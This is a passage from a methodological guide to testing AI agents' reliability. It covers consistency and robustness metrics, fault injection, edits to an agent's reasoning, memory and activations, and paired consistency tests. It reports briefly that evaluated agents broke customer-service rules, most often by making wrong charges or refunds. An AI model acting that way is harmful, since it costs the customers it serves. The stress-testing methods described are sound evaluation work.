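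An edit adds, removes or replaces one action. Suppose the shop's agent looks up the account, looks up the order and makes the exchange, then swaps the two lookups on the next attempt. Both attempts contain the same actions, so the mix scores 1. Turning one sequence into the other takes two replacements among three actions, so the order scores 1 − 2/3, or 0.33. An agent that always works the same way is easier to audit, but varying the route may be an advantage in creative or exploratory work, where Rabanser and colleagues suggest leaving the measure out.

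### Rewording the request

Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o write five new versions of each request in a casual typing style, with abbreviations, missing words and typos. In tau-bench, they also instructed the simulated customer to keep this style in later messages.

The published examples show why somebody has to check such rewordings. One request asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located. A reworded version names France and Paris, so the agent no longer has to identify them. In another example, from a harsher setting that the main results don't use, a traveller with "3 checked bags" becomes one who will have "a few bags with me", three in total. That could mean hand luggage, so an agent could read the request correctly and still book the wrong thing.

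*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) accepts a change if it leaves the correct answer the same and removes nothing needed to find it. A language model checked 100 samples for every combination of benchmark and type of change, and three experts checked 35 samples for each of the riskiest types. The changes kept all the crucial information in 99.8% of the cases judged.

That rule wouldn't catch the version that names Paris, because that version adds information. A stricter check is to list the facts in the original request, have someone who hasn't seen the list extract the facts from the new version, and reject the version if either list contains a fact the other lacks.

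It's also best to separate rewording from changes that make the task harder. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) has a light level, which uses synonyms, different date formats and reordered conditions, and a medium level, which adds irrelevant details and mid-task corrections. An agent that handles synonyms but misses a correction has trouble updating its plan, which is a different fault from sensitivity to wording.

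### Changing the tools' format

Renaming the field "status" to "order_state" was one such change. Rabanser and colleagues made similar changes to tau-bench's airline domain. In the tools' replies, they changed "flight_number" to "flightNumber", 14:00:00 to 2:00 PM, and "confirmed" to "CONFIRMED", and they wrapped each reply in an extra layer of formatting. They also renamed the tools' inputs. The agent saw the new names, and a program translated its calls back to the old ones before running them.

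This translation keeps the database and the scoring the same. The tester can confirm this by running the scripted solution through the new interface and comparing the final database with the original one.

The new names must also make sense to someone who has never seen the old ones. The study's harshest setting, which the main results don't use, can replace "basic_economy" with "Y". Airlines normally use Y for full-fare economy, so an agent trained on that convention would be more likely to make a mistake. A tester can find such problems by asking a person to do the task using only the new documentation.

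### Making tools fail

To test fault tolerance, the tester puts a program between the agent and its tools. The program sometimes returns an error instead of the tool's reply. Rabanser and colleagues set the chance of a fault at 20% per call. Of these faults, 30% were timeouts, 25% server errors, 20% refusals due to too many requests, and 15% network failures. The remaining 10% were incomplete, garbled or empty replies.

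A task with faults is still solvable if the agent can complete it by retrying or using another tool. A scripted agent that retries sensibly should therefore pass under the same faults. If a fault is permanent and there is no other way to complete the task, the agent should tell the customer or hand over to a person, and the tester should score those runs separately.

Tools that change data need extra care. If the exchange tool times out after recording an exchange, an agent that retries may cause an error or a second exchange. The tester has to decide whether each fault occurs before or after the change, and the agent needs some way to check whether the change was made.

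A fixed chance of a fault per call also makes long tasks harder than short ones. At 20%, the chance of at least one fault is 49% for a task with three calls and 96% for one with 15. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) notes this effect and gives every system it compares the same set of random seeds, so that none has worse luck than another. *ToolMisuseBench* (2026) makes each run exactly repeatable and separates changes in a tool's format from timeouts, rate limits and authorization failures, which helps the tester identify what went wrong.

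The most difficult faults produce no error message. The *Self-Healing* study tests these separately, using a tool that returns a plausible but wrong result. Retrying doesn't help unless the agent first notices that something is wrong, so a combined score would mix the ability to notice a fault with the ability to recover from it.

### Comparing each change with the baseline

Rabanser and colleagues summarise each kind of change with a robustness ratio:

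robustness ratio = min(accuracy with the change / baseline accuracy, 1)

Suppose rewording lowers one agent's accuracy from 80% to 60% and another's from 40% to 36%. The second agent looks more robust when measured by the ratio of reworded to original accuracy, which is 0.90 for the second and 0.75 for the first. A buyer who expects messy requests would still want the first agent, because it completes more of the reworded tasks.

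Capping the ratio at 1 hides improvements. An agent that goes from 50% to 60% gets the same ratio as one that stays at 50%, although the increase could mean that the new version of the task contains a hint, as the one about Paris does. Benchmarks should report both accuracies alongside an uncapped ratio.

The ratio can also miss changes in individual tasks, because it compares averages. If an agent gains ten tasks and loses ten others, the ratio is 1. A paired test avoids this by comparing each task with itself under the two conditions. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues count a task as reliably solved if every attempt succeeds, and then use McNemar's test on the tasks that gained or lost this status:

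χ² = (gained − lost)² / (gained + lost)

A McNemar's test value above 3.84 is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If an agent gains 10 tasks and loses 30, the value is 10. If it gains 80 and loses 100, the net loss is the same, but the value is only 2.2, so chance could easily explain it. A second test, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, uses the number of successes per task, so it can detect a change from one success in three to two.

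One experiment tested whether cosmetic changes to the desktop affect agents' reliability. In one condition, each agent attempted every task three times in the same environment. In the other, it made one attempt in that environment and two in environments that differed only in appearance. The share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved in all three attempts fell from 61.2% in the first condition to 55.7% in the second, a significant net loss of 20 tasks. GPT-5 had a net loss of 10 tasks and Kimi a net loss of 1, neither of them significant. Kimi had fewer such tasks to lose, since it solved only 35.7% of tasks in all three attempts in the first condition.

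Removing the randomness from the models' choice of tokens gave mixed results. The share of tasks solved in all three attempts rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for a small Qwen model. All three still solved some tasks on one attempt and failed them on another, so the result of one run at a temperature of 0 may not predict the result of the next.

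### Fifteen models through the full protocol

The Princeton study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and May 2026. The newest are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, from April and May 2026. Each model attempted 165 GAIA questions and the 26 checked tau-bench tasks five times. The study also tested the models with the rewordings, format changes and tool faults. After finishing a task, each model rated its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o then checked the records for broken rules and judged how serious each violation was.

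The tracker has no results for newer models, and the researchers say they haven't yet evaluated Claude Opus 4.8. The table gives the range of the tracker's scores for the 15 models, with medians calculated from the individual values. Higher is better on all twelve measures.

| Measure | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Trajectory consistency: mix of actions | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
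| Trajectory consistency: order of actions | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Consistency of cost, time and other resources | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Robustness to tool faults | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to changed formats | 0.82 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Calibration (1 minus the expected calibration error) | 0.36 | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| Discrimination (AUROC) | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
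| 1 minus the Brier score | 0.43 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Share of tasks with no rule broken | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Mildness of the violations that occurred | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.88 |

**Consistency.** Outcome consistency was low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between attempts because they have more ways to solve a task. They also conclude that agents reliably choose similar actions but vary the order. Part of the difference between consistency in choice and in order comes from the measures, because two runs with the same order must have the same mix of actions, but two runs with the same mix can differ in order.

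**Tool faults and changed formats.** Most models scored close to 1 on both tests, and Rabanser and colleagues conclude that agents handle real technical failures well. Their printed code suggests that the fault test is milder than its 20% fault rate implies. When a fault occurs, the program that injected it retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, then 50%, then 70% chance of success. The agent sees an error only if all three retries fail, which happens on about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). An agent making ten calls per task would therefore see an error in about 19% of its tasks, rather than the 89% it would see without the retries.

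As the code stands, the high scores are weak evidence of fault tolerance. They would be stronger evidence if the agent made the retries itself, as the study's text describes. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026), which also injects faults between the agent and its tools, has the subtitle "Scale Does Not Purchase Fault Tolerance". Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that the format changes were also mild and didn't include major updates to a database or tool.

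**Rewording.** Robustness to rewording varied much more. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on tau-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues think this is because GAIA gives agents more freedom. A customer-service agent on tau-bench has only a few valid actions to choose from, whereas an agent that slightly misreads a GAIA question may start a different web search.

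The rewording ratio can also miss changes on individual tasks because it compares averages. The model with the lowest outcome consistency, 0.55, has the highest rewording ratio, 0.96. Its results on individual tasks vary widely between attempts, but its average hardly changes when the tasks are reworded. The ratio is also uncertain because tau-bench has only 26 tasks here, so a model that solves 20 with the original wording and 19 after rewording has a ratio of 0.95.

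Newer models' confidence was better calibrated, especially for Claude models. Discrimination, or how well confidence separates successful runs from failed ones, improved on tau-bench but stayed flat or got worse on GAIA. Even on tau-bench, most models' confidence was no better than random selection at picking out the runs to trust, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better.

**Safety.** The newest models broke fewer rules. The most common violation on tau-bench was a wrong charge or refund. Rabanser and colleagues describe most violations as low to moderate in severity. A model whose violations were all moderate would score 0.5 on their scale, so the tracker's median of 0.47 is closer to moderate than to low.

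The overall reliability score excludes safety because a good average could hide a rare disaster. The score rose only slightly over the 24 months, while accuracy rose steadily.

### How much of prompt sensitivity comes from the scoring

Many earlier studies found that models are sensitive to wording. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews this work, including a study of 20 models on 39 tasks in which paraphrasing the instructions changed the models' scores and ranking. In another study, Llama 2 70B's scores with the best and worst prompts differed by 45 percentage points. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) found that two small models lost 6 to 10 points when questions from ARC, a science test, were reworded, and suggests that the models may have partly memorised the originals.

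Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from rigid scoring. A common way to score multiple-choice tests uses only the probabilities the model assigns to the listed options, not the answer it writes. On open questions, the scoring may reject a correct answer because of its phrasing. A new prompt can therefore lower the score by changing the form of the answer, even if the model still gets the question right.

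One study tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 versions of the instructions. It scored the answers in two ways, with the usual method and with a language model that judged whether each answer was correct. For Gemma 2 on the harder ARC questions, the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 versions was 28 percentage points with the usual scoring and 0.5 with the model judge. The judge also made the ranking of four open-weight models more stable, raising the average correlation between versions from 0.30 to 0.92. On MATH, where the usual scoring already recognises equivalent expressions, the two methods gave similar results, so good scoring rules can work as well as a judge.

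A model's average score can stay stable while its answers to individual questions change between right and wrong. Hua and colleagues had people mark the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 versions. The models got only 73% of the questions either right every time or wrong every time, and only 52% on GPQA. They always chose the most probable token, so random sampling can't explain the changes. Hua and colleagues treat the 73% as further evidence of stability, which is reasonable if the goal is only to rank models. But for a customer with a single request, a chance of more than one in four that some other wording would change the outcome is high. The 12 versions also varied only the instructions around the questions, not the questions themselves.

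Romanou and colleagues tested newer models on six multiple-choice benchmarks and changed the questions as well. Typos and other changes to words and spacing did far more damage than paraphrases in nearly every model:

| Model | Accuracy lost to word-level changes, in points | Accuracy lost to paraphrases, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, with minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 5.7 |
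| Six open-weight models | 7.1 to 9.4 | 0 to 1.2 |

These figures are for the most harmful change in each group, so a typical typo has a smaller effect. Romanou and colleagues add that GPT-4o, which wrote the paraphrases, may have made some questions easier by using more standard language.

They also calculate that different versions of the same question account for up to half of the variation in some models' results. They treat this as an upper limit because they ran each version only once, so the figure includes ordinary variation between runs.

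Identical repeats let the tester separate the effect of wording from run-to-run variation. Romanou and colleagues measure variation within one question as p(1 − p), where p is the share of versions answered correctly. Outcome consistency, (2p − 1)², depends on the same quantity because it equals 1 − 4p(1 − p). The tester can therefore calculate outcome consistency once for five identical repeats and once for five rewordings, each run once. If an agent scores 0.80 on the repeats and 0.79 on the rewordings, the wording has little effect. If it scores 0.60 on the rewordings, the wording changes many outcomes, even if average accuracy is the same. Using five runs in both cases keeps the small-sample error roughly equal.

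The Princeton results on rewording don't establish what caused the losses or why they were larger on GAIA. The reworded requests combined new phrasing with typos and abbreviations, so the typos may have caused much of the loss. Scoring could explain the larger losses on GAIA. Tau-bench mainly checks the database, so the agent's phrasing rarely matters, whereas GAIA requires an almost exact match with a short answer. A casual rewording might drop a detail about the required format, or lead the agent to answer in a different form. Having people re-mark the rejected GAIA answers would show how many were correct, and testing typos and paraphrases separately would show how much each contributes to the losses.

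## Disturbing the system's own working state during a run

A tester can change an agent's working state in the middle of a task, such as a line of its reasoning or a note in its memory, and see whether the agent recovers. This differs from rewording a request or breaking a tool, which changes what reaches the agent from outside.

The best comparison for a disturbed run is usually a copy of the same run. The tester lets the agent work up to a chosen step, saves its context, memory, files and database, and runs multiple copies from that point. Some copies continue unchanged, some get the disturbance, and some get a sham change, which alters the same item in a way that shouldn't matter, such as rewording a note. Without the sham copies, the tester can't tell whether the agent reacted to the false content or to the edit itself. Each group needs many copies because even identical runs often end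 differently.

| What the tester disturbs | Change and timing | What counts as recovery | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Add a pattern at one layer for a few steps, then stop | The output returns to the task | A random pattern of equal strength, and no pattern |
| Written reasoning | Insert a false statement before the agent acts on it, or cut the reasoning short | The agent rechecks the statement, or resumes, and gets the right result | A true sentence of the same length, or no interruption |
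| Memory | Replace a stored fact with an outdated one between two steps | The agent checks the source and corrects the entry | The same fact in other words |
| Plan | Delete or swap a step once work has begun | The agent restores the step or reaches the goal another way | The same plan with new numbering |
| Regulated variable | Push it out of range, for example by draining a simulated battery | The variable returns to its range and stays there | The same run without the push, and a fixed routine |

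An agent resists a disturbance if it never goes wrong afterward, and recovers if it goes wrong and then repairs the mistake. Suppose a tester puts a false note into 50 copies of a run for each of two agents. Agent A ignores the note in 30 copies, acts on it in 20, and repairs the mistake in 8 of those. Agent B ignores it in 10, acts on it in 40, and repairs 28. Both finish 38 of the 50 correctly, but A resists 60% of the time and recovers from 40% of its mistakes, while B resists 20% of the time and recovers from 70%. If a wrong action is expensive or irreversible, A is the better choice.

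### Editing the reasoning, the memory and the plan

In the Rossi run, a tester could insert the false statement that each item can have its own exchange into the agent's reasoning, just before the first call to the exchange tool. The policy, which allows one exchange per order, is still in the context, so the agent can recover by rereading it and asking about other items. After the first exchange goes through, the agent can no longer make the second, and the best it can do is admit the mistake and hand over. The tester should therefore insert the statement at several points and decide beforehand what counts as recovery at each.

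The false line should also read like the agent's own work. A line from one of the agent's failed runs on the same task is better than one the tester makes up, because the agent might reject a made-up line for its style.

If an agent still gets the correct result after a tester inserts a false line into its written reasoning, it may have spotted the error, or the written reasoning may have little influence on what it does. To check whether the reasoning has an influence, the tester can also insert a correct and useful line into runs that usually fail. If neither line changes the outcome, the agent probably isn't relying on the text, and its resistance to the false line is weak evidence that it spotted the error.

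To test interruptions, the tester stops the agent's reasoning a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. One copy must answer immediately, which shows how far the agent had got. Another resumes after the pause, and the tester compares it with copies that never stopped. If the interruption brings new information, such as a customer changing her mind, the correct result changes too, so the tester compares the interrupted copies with fresh runs that had the information from the start. If the interrupted copies do worse, the abandoned reasoning is hurting their performance.

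A mistake can also lead to further mistakes. To test for this, the tester replaces one correct intermediate result with a wrong one and checks the later steps. Steps that use the result will go wrong simply because their input is wrong. If steps that don't use it also have more errors than usual, the mistake has made the agent less reliable in general.

These edits all require access to the model's reasoning, which open-weight models provide but many companies withhold. Memory and plans are easier to reach because the scaffold usually stores them, but the tester still has to specify which store the edit changes. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, distinguish conversation context, memory of past episodes, a resumable task record and a learned skill. If a tester edits a stored note but leaves the original fact in the conversation, the agent can read it there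 and appear to have recovered its memory.

### Removing a part of the network

A lesion study removes part of a system and checks which abilities disappear. Phua (2025), in *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, did this to small neural-network agents that moved around a grid. Each agent saw one of two cues, which noise sometimes obscured, and had to go to one of two zones to show which cue it had seen. On half of the trials, it also gave its confidence.

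The agents stored what they had seen in a workspace with four slots. A separate module, the self-model, took as input a summary of the workspace together with the agent's other memory and its intended action, and passed a compressed version to the part of the network that output the agent's confidence. Phua ran each trained agent twice, once intact and once with the self-model's output set to zero.

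| Average over 20 trained agents | Intact | Self-model removed |
|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy | 88.5% | 88.2% |
| AUROC of confidence | 0.92 | 0.50 |

Phua describes this as a loss of calibration, but AUROC measures discrimination. Without the self-model, the agents gave a confidence of about 0.54 on every trial, so their confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. It was also poorly calibrated, since the agents were right 88% of the time.

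The design made this split almost inevitable. The self-model was the confidence output's only input, so setting it to zero could only produce a constant. Removing the self-model could hardly affect the actions, which bypassed it. Phua chose this wiring to get a clean separation. A more informative test would let the confidence output read the workspace as well and check whether that output still came to depend on the self-model.

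Phua also left the self-model in place and removed the workspace that it monitored. Under the scoring used for this comparison, AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.49. The agents declined to bet on their answer 13.6% of the time, up from 4.4%. They still bet in most cases, so the self-model didn't reliably detect the loss of its main source of information.

We can learn little about language models from these agents. They learned by imitating a program that already had the answers, in episodes of at most 32 steps, and Phua trained their confidence directly on whether their decisions were correct. A language model has no module labelled as a self-model, and the same layers contribute to its answers and its confidence. Removing one part might damage both, or other parts might compensate.

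The method is still worth copying. A tester could remove one pattern of activity from a language model and compare the effect with that of removing random patterns of the same size. The evidence would be good if removing the chosen pattern, but not the random ones, reduced the AUROC of the model's confidence without lowering its accuracy on the same questions.

### Adding noise or steering the activations

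In another experiment, Phua added random noise to the workspace every time the agent wrote to it and looked for the noise level at which accuracy fell to 75%. For agents with a workspace and no self-model, that level was about 0.04, on a scale where the workspace's normal activity has a variance of 1. Agents with a self-model were still more than 80% accurate at 0.5, the highest level tested.

The agents kept their advantage under noise when Phua switched the self-model off and based their actions directly on the workspace, so something in their design or training other than self-monitoring must have made them robust. The advantage also varied. In a smaller check, two of five agents fell to 75% at a noise level of about 0.17.

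Since the noise continued throughout the run, this experiment measured resistance. To measure recovery, the tester has to stop the disturbance and keep scoring. Lindsey's injected concepts would work as the disturbance, although the tester would no longer be checking whether the model can report them. A tester could have a model write out a ten-line calculation, inject the pattern for "bread" during lines 3 to 5, and record the first line from which everything is correct again.

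In some copies, the pattern should stay on until the end, because a model that returns to the calculation only after the pattern stops may have done nothing to recover. If it returns while the pattern is still on, it has overcome the pattern. The tester should also make copies with the affected lines removed from the context. If the model does better in those copies, the text it wrote under the pattern was causing the trouble, which is a problem of corrupted reasoning.

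### Keeping a variable within its range

Recovery is easiest to define for a variable that the system has to regulate. The idea of such a variable comes from W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. As Lee, Oh and colleagues (2023) explain in *Life-Inspired Interoceptive Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous and Adaptive Agents*, Ashby described survival as keeping certain "essential variables" within bounds. An animal's essential variables include its body temperature, blood glucose and blood pressure. When something outside the animal pushes one of these out of bounds, the animal has to act to bring it back.

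Lee and colleagues distinguish these internal variables from external ones. The weather affects body temperature only through a boundary such as the skin, and body temperature also has its own dynamics. Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, adds that an internal variable has to influence what the agent does. Under this requirement, a robot's battery reading that only goes into a log is telemetry rather than an internal variable.

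Homeostatic reinforcement learning turns this into a goal that an agent can learn. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding some outcomes more than others. Keramati and Gutkin based the reward on the agent's internal state, and Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021) give the formula in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*. The agent's "drive" at time t is its distance from the ideal values, or set points:

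d(x_t) = (Σ |x*_i − x_i,t|ⁿ)^(1/m)

Here x_i,t is the current value of variable i and x*_i is its set point. With n = 2 and m = 1, the drive is the squared distance:

d(x_t) = Σ (x*_i − x_i,t)²

The reward for each step is the fall in drive, d(x_t) − d(x_t+1). If the only variable is 4 units from its set point and the agent brings it to within 2 units, the reward is 16 − 4 = 12. Bringing it from 2 units to 0 earns 4. Because the distance is squared, a correction of the same size earns a larger reward when the variable is further from its set point.

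Reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1. Writing d_t for the drive at time t and adding up all the discounted rewards gives:

Σ γᵗ (d_t − d_t+1) = d_0 − (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ d_t+1

The starting drive d_0 is fixed, so the agent can increase its total reward only by reducing its discounted future drive. Keramati and Gutkin showed that maximising the reward is therefore equivalent to minimising deviations from the set point.

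Without discounting, the intermediate terms cancel and the total reward is just the first drive minus the last. A benchmark that simply added up the rewards would give a slow recovery the same score as a quick one. It's better to record the deviations themselves. In this example, the tolerated deviation is 5 and the tester takes five readings after a disturbance:

| Agent | Deviation at each reading | Back in range at | Total deviation |
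|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20, 15, 10, 5, 0 | Fourth reading | 50 |
| B | 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | Never | 100 |
| C | 20, 20, 20, 20, 0 | Fifth reading | 80 |

If the drive is the plain distance and rewards are not discounted, A and C both earn a total of 20. A did better than C on recovery time and total deviation. Agent B failed to recover, regardless of the reward it earned at its task in the meantime.

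Combining task reward and deviation into one score can hide a failure to come back into range. Candia-Rivera proposes subtracting a weighted deviation penalty from the task reward, and suggests that this may prevent task success from making up for severe internal instability. But a large enough task reward can outweigh any finite penalty. Suppose the penalty is the total deviation with a weight of 1, which comes to 50 for A and 100 for B. If A's task reward is 100 and B's is 500, A scores 50 and B scores 400, even though B never comes back into range.

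The tester should also require the variable to stay in range for a set number of readings, because a variable that swings wildly will pass through its range without settling there. Total deviations are comparable only between runs of the same length with readings at the same intervals.

The variable also has to change on its own. Laurencon and colleagues point out that in the original theory the internal state stayed fixed unless the agent acted, so an agent could reach its set point once and never act again. In their version, the state keeps changing and the agent has to keep correcting it.

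Draining a robot's battery at unpredictable moments reveals whether it only recharges on a fixed schedule, because such a robot won't go to the charger any sooner after a sudden loss. A language-model agent can take the same test with a simulated battery. If the scaffold displays the charge, though, the test mostly measures control, as with the displayed token counter.

### When the agent's own abilities change

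A disturbance can also change what the agent's actions do. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) describes a game in which a language model has to find three key fragments on a grid and leave through a door. It sees only the cells around it but can use energy to scan more. Every 100 steps, the agent "drifts", meaning that its moves may fail more often or its scans may use more energy. The map looks the same, but the game's log records failed moves, so the agent could work out that something about itself has changed.

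Pezeshkpour and Hruschka tested five models on 50 games at each of three grid sizes. GPT-5.2 won 48% of games on the smallest grid and 26% on the largest. Gemini 3 Pro did best on the largest grid, with 38%. Qwen3 won one game in total. The games also included noisy observations, changing weather, spreading hazards and sudden moves to another cell, so these figures don't isolate the effect of drift.

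Drift probably had little effect on the wins. For the four stronger models, winning runs averaged between 23 and 85 steps, so a typical win came before the first drift. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka tested several of the disturbances separately, but not drift.

A test of drift would pick an early point, say step 20, and continue from there in three groups of copies: one without drift, one where drift starts unannounced, and one where drift starts with a message giving the new failure rate and energy costs. Suppose the groups need 40, 65 and 50 more steps to win, in that order. Drift then adds 10 steps even for an agent that knows about it. Having to discover the change adds another 15, and only those 15 reflect the agent's self-monitoring.

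Disturbances don't always hurt performance. In the separate tests, GPT-5.2 won nearly every game when the game moved it to a fixed cell every 10 steps, perhaps because this helped it explore. Each setting had only five games, so the result may be due to chance, but testers should report improvements as well as declines.

### How far a procedure can be extended

Long runs can go wrong without any outside disturbance, because the system loses track of what it is doing. Dai and Fan tested this in *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* by giving a model a list such as "a, a, a, a" and asking how many items it contained, with tools switched off. The task requires little knowledge or reading comprehension, so its difficulty comes almost entirely from the length of the list.

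The test starts with 16 lists of around 32 items, with lengths chosen at random within 20% of that number. The model passes if its average error is below 5% of the nominal length, and the lists then get longer. When the model fails, the test narrows the range between the longest length it passed and the shortest it failed. Dai and Fan estimate that guessing would pass about 0.025% of the time. However, passing does not require exact counting, since a model that is always off by 4 on lists of about 100 would pass.

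All 126 model versions tested had a limit on how high they could count correctly, and for long-context models it was generally far below the amount of text they can accept. The models usually failed suddenly, counting correctly up to a point and then jumping to round numbers such as 500 or 1,000, even when the true count was far from those numbers. Versions with extra reasoning often used several times as many tokens for little or no improvement.

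Dai and Fan examined the internal activations of Gemma 3 27B, which first miscounted at 27 items. While the model counted correctly, its activations moved along one direction as the count increased. This pattern broke down at the same point as the answers. To test whether the activations affected the answer, they took activations from lists of 1 to 26 items and inserted them into a run with 10 items. Replacing the list items' activations in a middle layer strongly changed the answer.

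They then tried to repair failed counts in 40 trials by moving the activity along the counting direction to where it should have been for the true count, but this didn't reliably restore the right answer. A tester may therefore be able to read a state from the activations without being able to repair it through the same direction.

Doing something else at the same time also made the model lose count. Dai and Fan had GPT-5.4 mini count markers while it answered a reasoning or coding question. It made more counting errors than when the prompt contained irrelevant code of the same length, so the extra text alone didn't explain the errors. Keeping a second count interfered less than answering a question did.

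They conclude that language models rely on a limited supply of count-like internal states and don't reliably follow rules in general. The evidence for a limit on counting is good, but the wider conclusion is less secure because they examined the activity of only two models, and an agent with tools could count the list with one line of code. However, they also found a limit in a second procedure, matching tokens inside nested brackets, where the best model made 416 matches before breaking down.

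### Losing track of the task or of oneself

Losing count is a loss of the task's state, even though the model stores the count in its own activations. The prompt asked only for a number, so the response doesn't show whether the model can detect that it has lost count. Asking for its confidence too would help. If confidence drops at the same length as accuracy, the model has some information about its own failure.

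The same distinction applies to an agent in a long session with a customer. It may forget that it has already booked an exchange, which is part of the task's state. Or it may not realise that its own state has changed because the scaffold has deleted the start of the conversation and left it to work from its notes.

A tester can check whether the agent has lost track of the task or of its own condition by continuing the run in four versions: with nothing added, with an accurate record of the task, with an accurate record of the agent's condition, and with both records. If the task record restores performance, the agent had lost track of the task, and if only the record of its condition helps, it had lost track of its condition.

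This works only if the agent uses the records, and Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, found that agents often don't. They had agents manage projects such as a purchase from suppliers, with steps that depended on one another and instructions that changed halfway through. An agent had to do each step once, when the user asked for it, and refuse steps that were blocked or cancelled. In one version, the agent had only the conversation. The others added an accurate checklist, an instruction for each turn, or that instruction and a program that refused wrong actions.

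| What Qwen3-235B received, without reasoning at each turn | Projects with no mistakes |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 38% |
| Accurate checklist | 55% |
| Instruction for each turn | 84% |
| Instruction and a program that refuses wrong actions | 98% |

In one project, the user mentioned a finished step again without asking the agent to repeat it. The checklist marked the step as done, and the agent noted this in its reply but booked the step again. A tester who saw only the second booking might have blamed the agent's memory.

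The 84% needs careful interpretation because the help included another call to the model, which first worked out which step the user meant. The 98% is even weaker evidence about the agent, since Zhang and colleagues calculate that an agent with no memory, which books whatever the user requests, would score 99% behind the same program. Letting the model reason at each turn also narrowed the differences between the versions.

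An agent may use a record better if it keeps the record itself. In these projects, agents that wrote their own unverified list of finished and cancelled steps did better than agents given the accurate checklist. The order was reversed on another benchmark, PM-Bench, where the agent has to recognise from ordinary text when it is time to do something. There, the program's mistakes about what was due made a smaller model do worse than it did with the conversation alone.

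## Testing consistency across contexts

Before testing an agent for consistency, the tester has to decide which differences between contexts should affect its answer, because that determines what counts as an error. If a customer of the online shop writes in Spanish instead of English, the agent should reply in Spanish but make the same decision about her exchange. If her order record shows "exchange requested" instead of "delivered", the decision should change.

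In a paired design, the tester writes two versions of a situation that differ in one respect and records before the run how the two answers should relate. The expectation is recorded first because someone who has already seen the results can justify almost any answer.

| Difference between the two versions | Expected relation |
|---|---|
| The customer is angry instead of polite | Same decision, though the tone may differ |
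| The customer claims, without proof, to work for the shop | Same decision |
| The order is already marked "exchange requested" | Different decision |
| The agent no longer has a refund tool | Different answer to "Can you refund me?" |

Paraphrased task instructions are another case where the answer should stay the same.

*When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026) applies the paired design to medical advice. Its benchmark, CareDistance, has 450 cases from eldercare, pediatrics and veterinary care. The facts about the patient stay fixed while the caregiver's preferences and persona vary. A preference for worse treatment made models switch to inappropriate care substantially more often than neutral conversation did. Whether the patient or the caregiver expressed the preference made little difference overall. This consistency may be a fault, since adults usually have more right to refuse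 treatment for themselves than for somebody in their care.

It isn't always obvious whether a model's answer should change with the context. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), models decided whether to buy a premium product after reading a cue about the purchase. Calling the purchase a special treat instead of a normal purchase raised the rate of premium choices by 248%, and paying with a gift card instead of a checking account raised it by 36%. A special treat is a reason to buy something better, so responding to that cue could be good service. The source of the money doesn't affect which product is better, although it influences human shoppers too. Whether the gift-card effect is an error depends on whether the model is supposed to predict what shoppers will buy or advise them.

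### Scoring both kinds of pair

Suppose a benchmark has 100 pairs of questions that should get the same answer and 100 pairs that should get different answers, and each question has two possible answers.

| System | Correct on same-answer pairs | Correct on change pairs | Difference in change rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never changes its answer | 100% | 0% | 0 points |
| Always changes its answer | 0% | 100% | 0 points |
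| Changes half the time at random | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| Usually responds to the relevant differences | 90% | 80% | 70 points |

The last column is the share of change pairs on which the system changes its answer, minus the share of same-answer pairs on which it does. Cacioli's withdraw delta compares right and wrong answers in the same way.

A benchmark that reported only same-answer pairs would give the top rank to a system that never changes its answer, even though that system would approve an exchange whatever the order record contained. Adding change pairs, where the correct answer differs, doesn't solve the problem if one kind of pair is much more common. With 180 same-answer pairs and 20 change pairs, that system would be correct on 90% of them.

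*Right vs. Right* (2024) tested for rigidity by giving models ethical dilemmas and then prompting them to favour the value they had not chosen. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, changed its choice in only 44.1% of scenarios when the prompt conveyed the preference through examples alone. These models are old, but the test usefully complements the many that reward only unchanged answers.

As with reworded requests, repeating an identical request shows how much of the change in answers is ordinary variation. The tester should also report how often both answers in a pair are correct, since a system can be consistently wrong.

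### Whether a system describes itself the same way

A model's description of itself should keep the same content when a tester rewords the question, translates it, or adds a leading remark such as "You must find this work boring." Role-play is harder to classify, because a model that a user has asked to play a pirate should talk like one but still answer truthfully if the user sincerely asks whether it is an AI.

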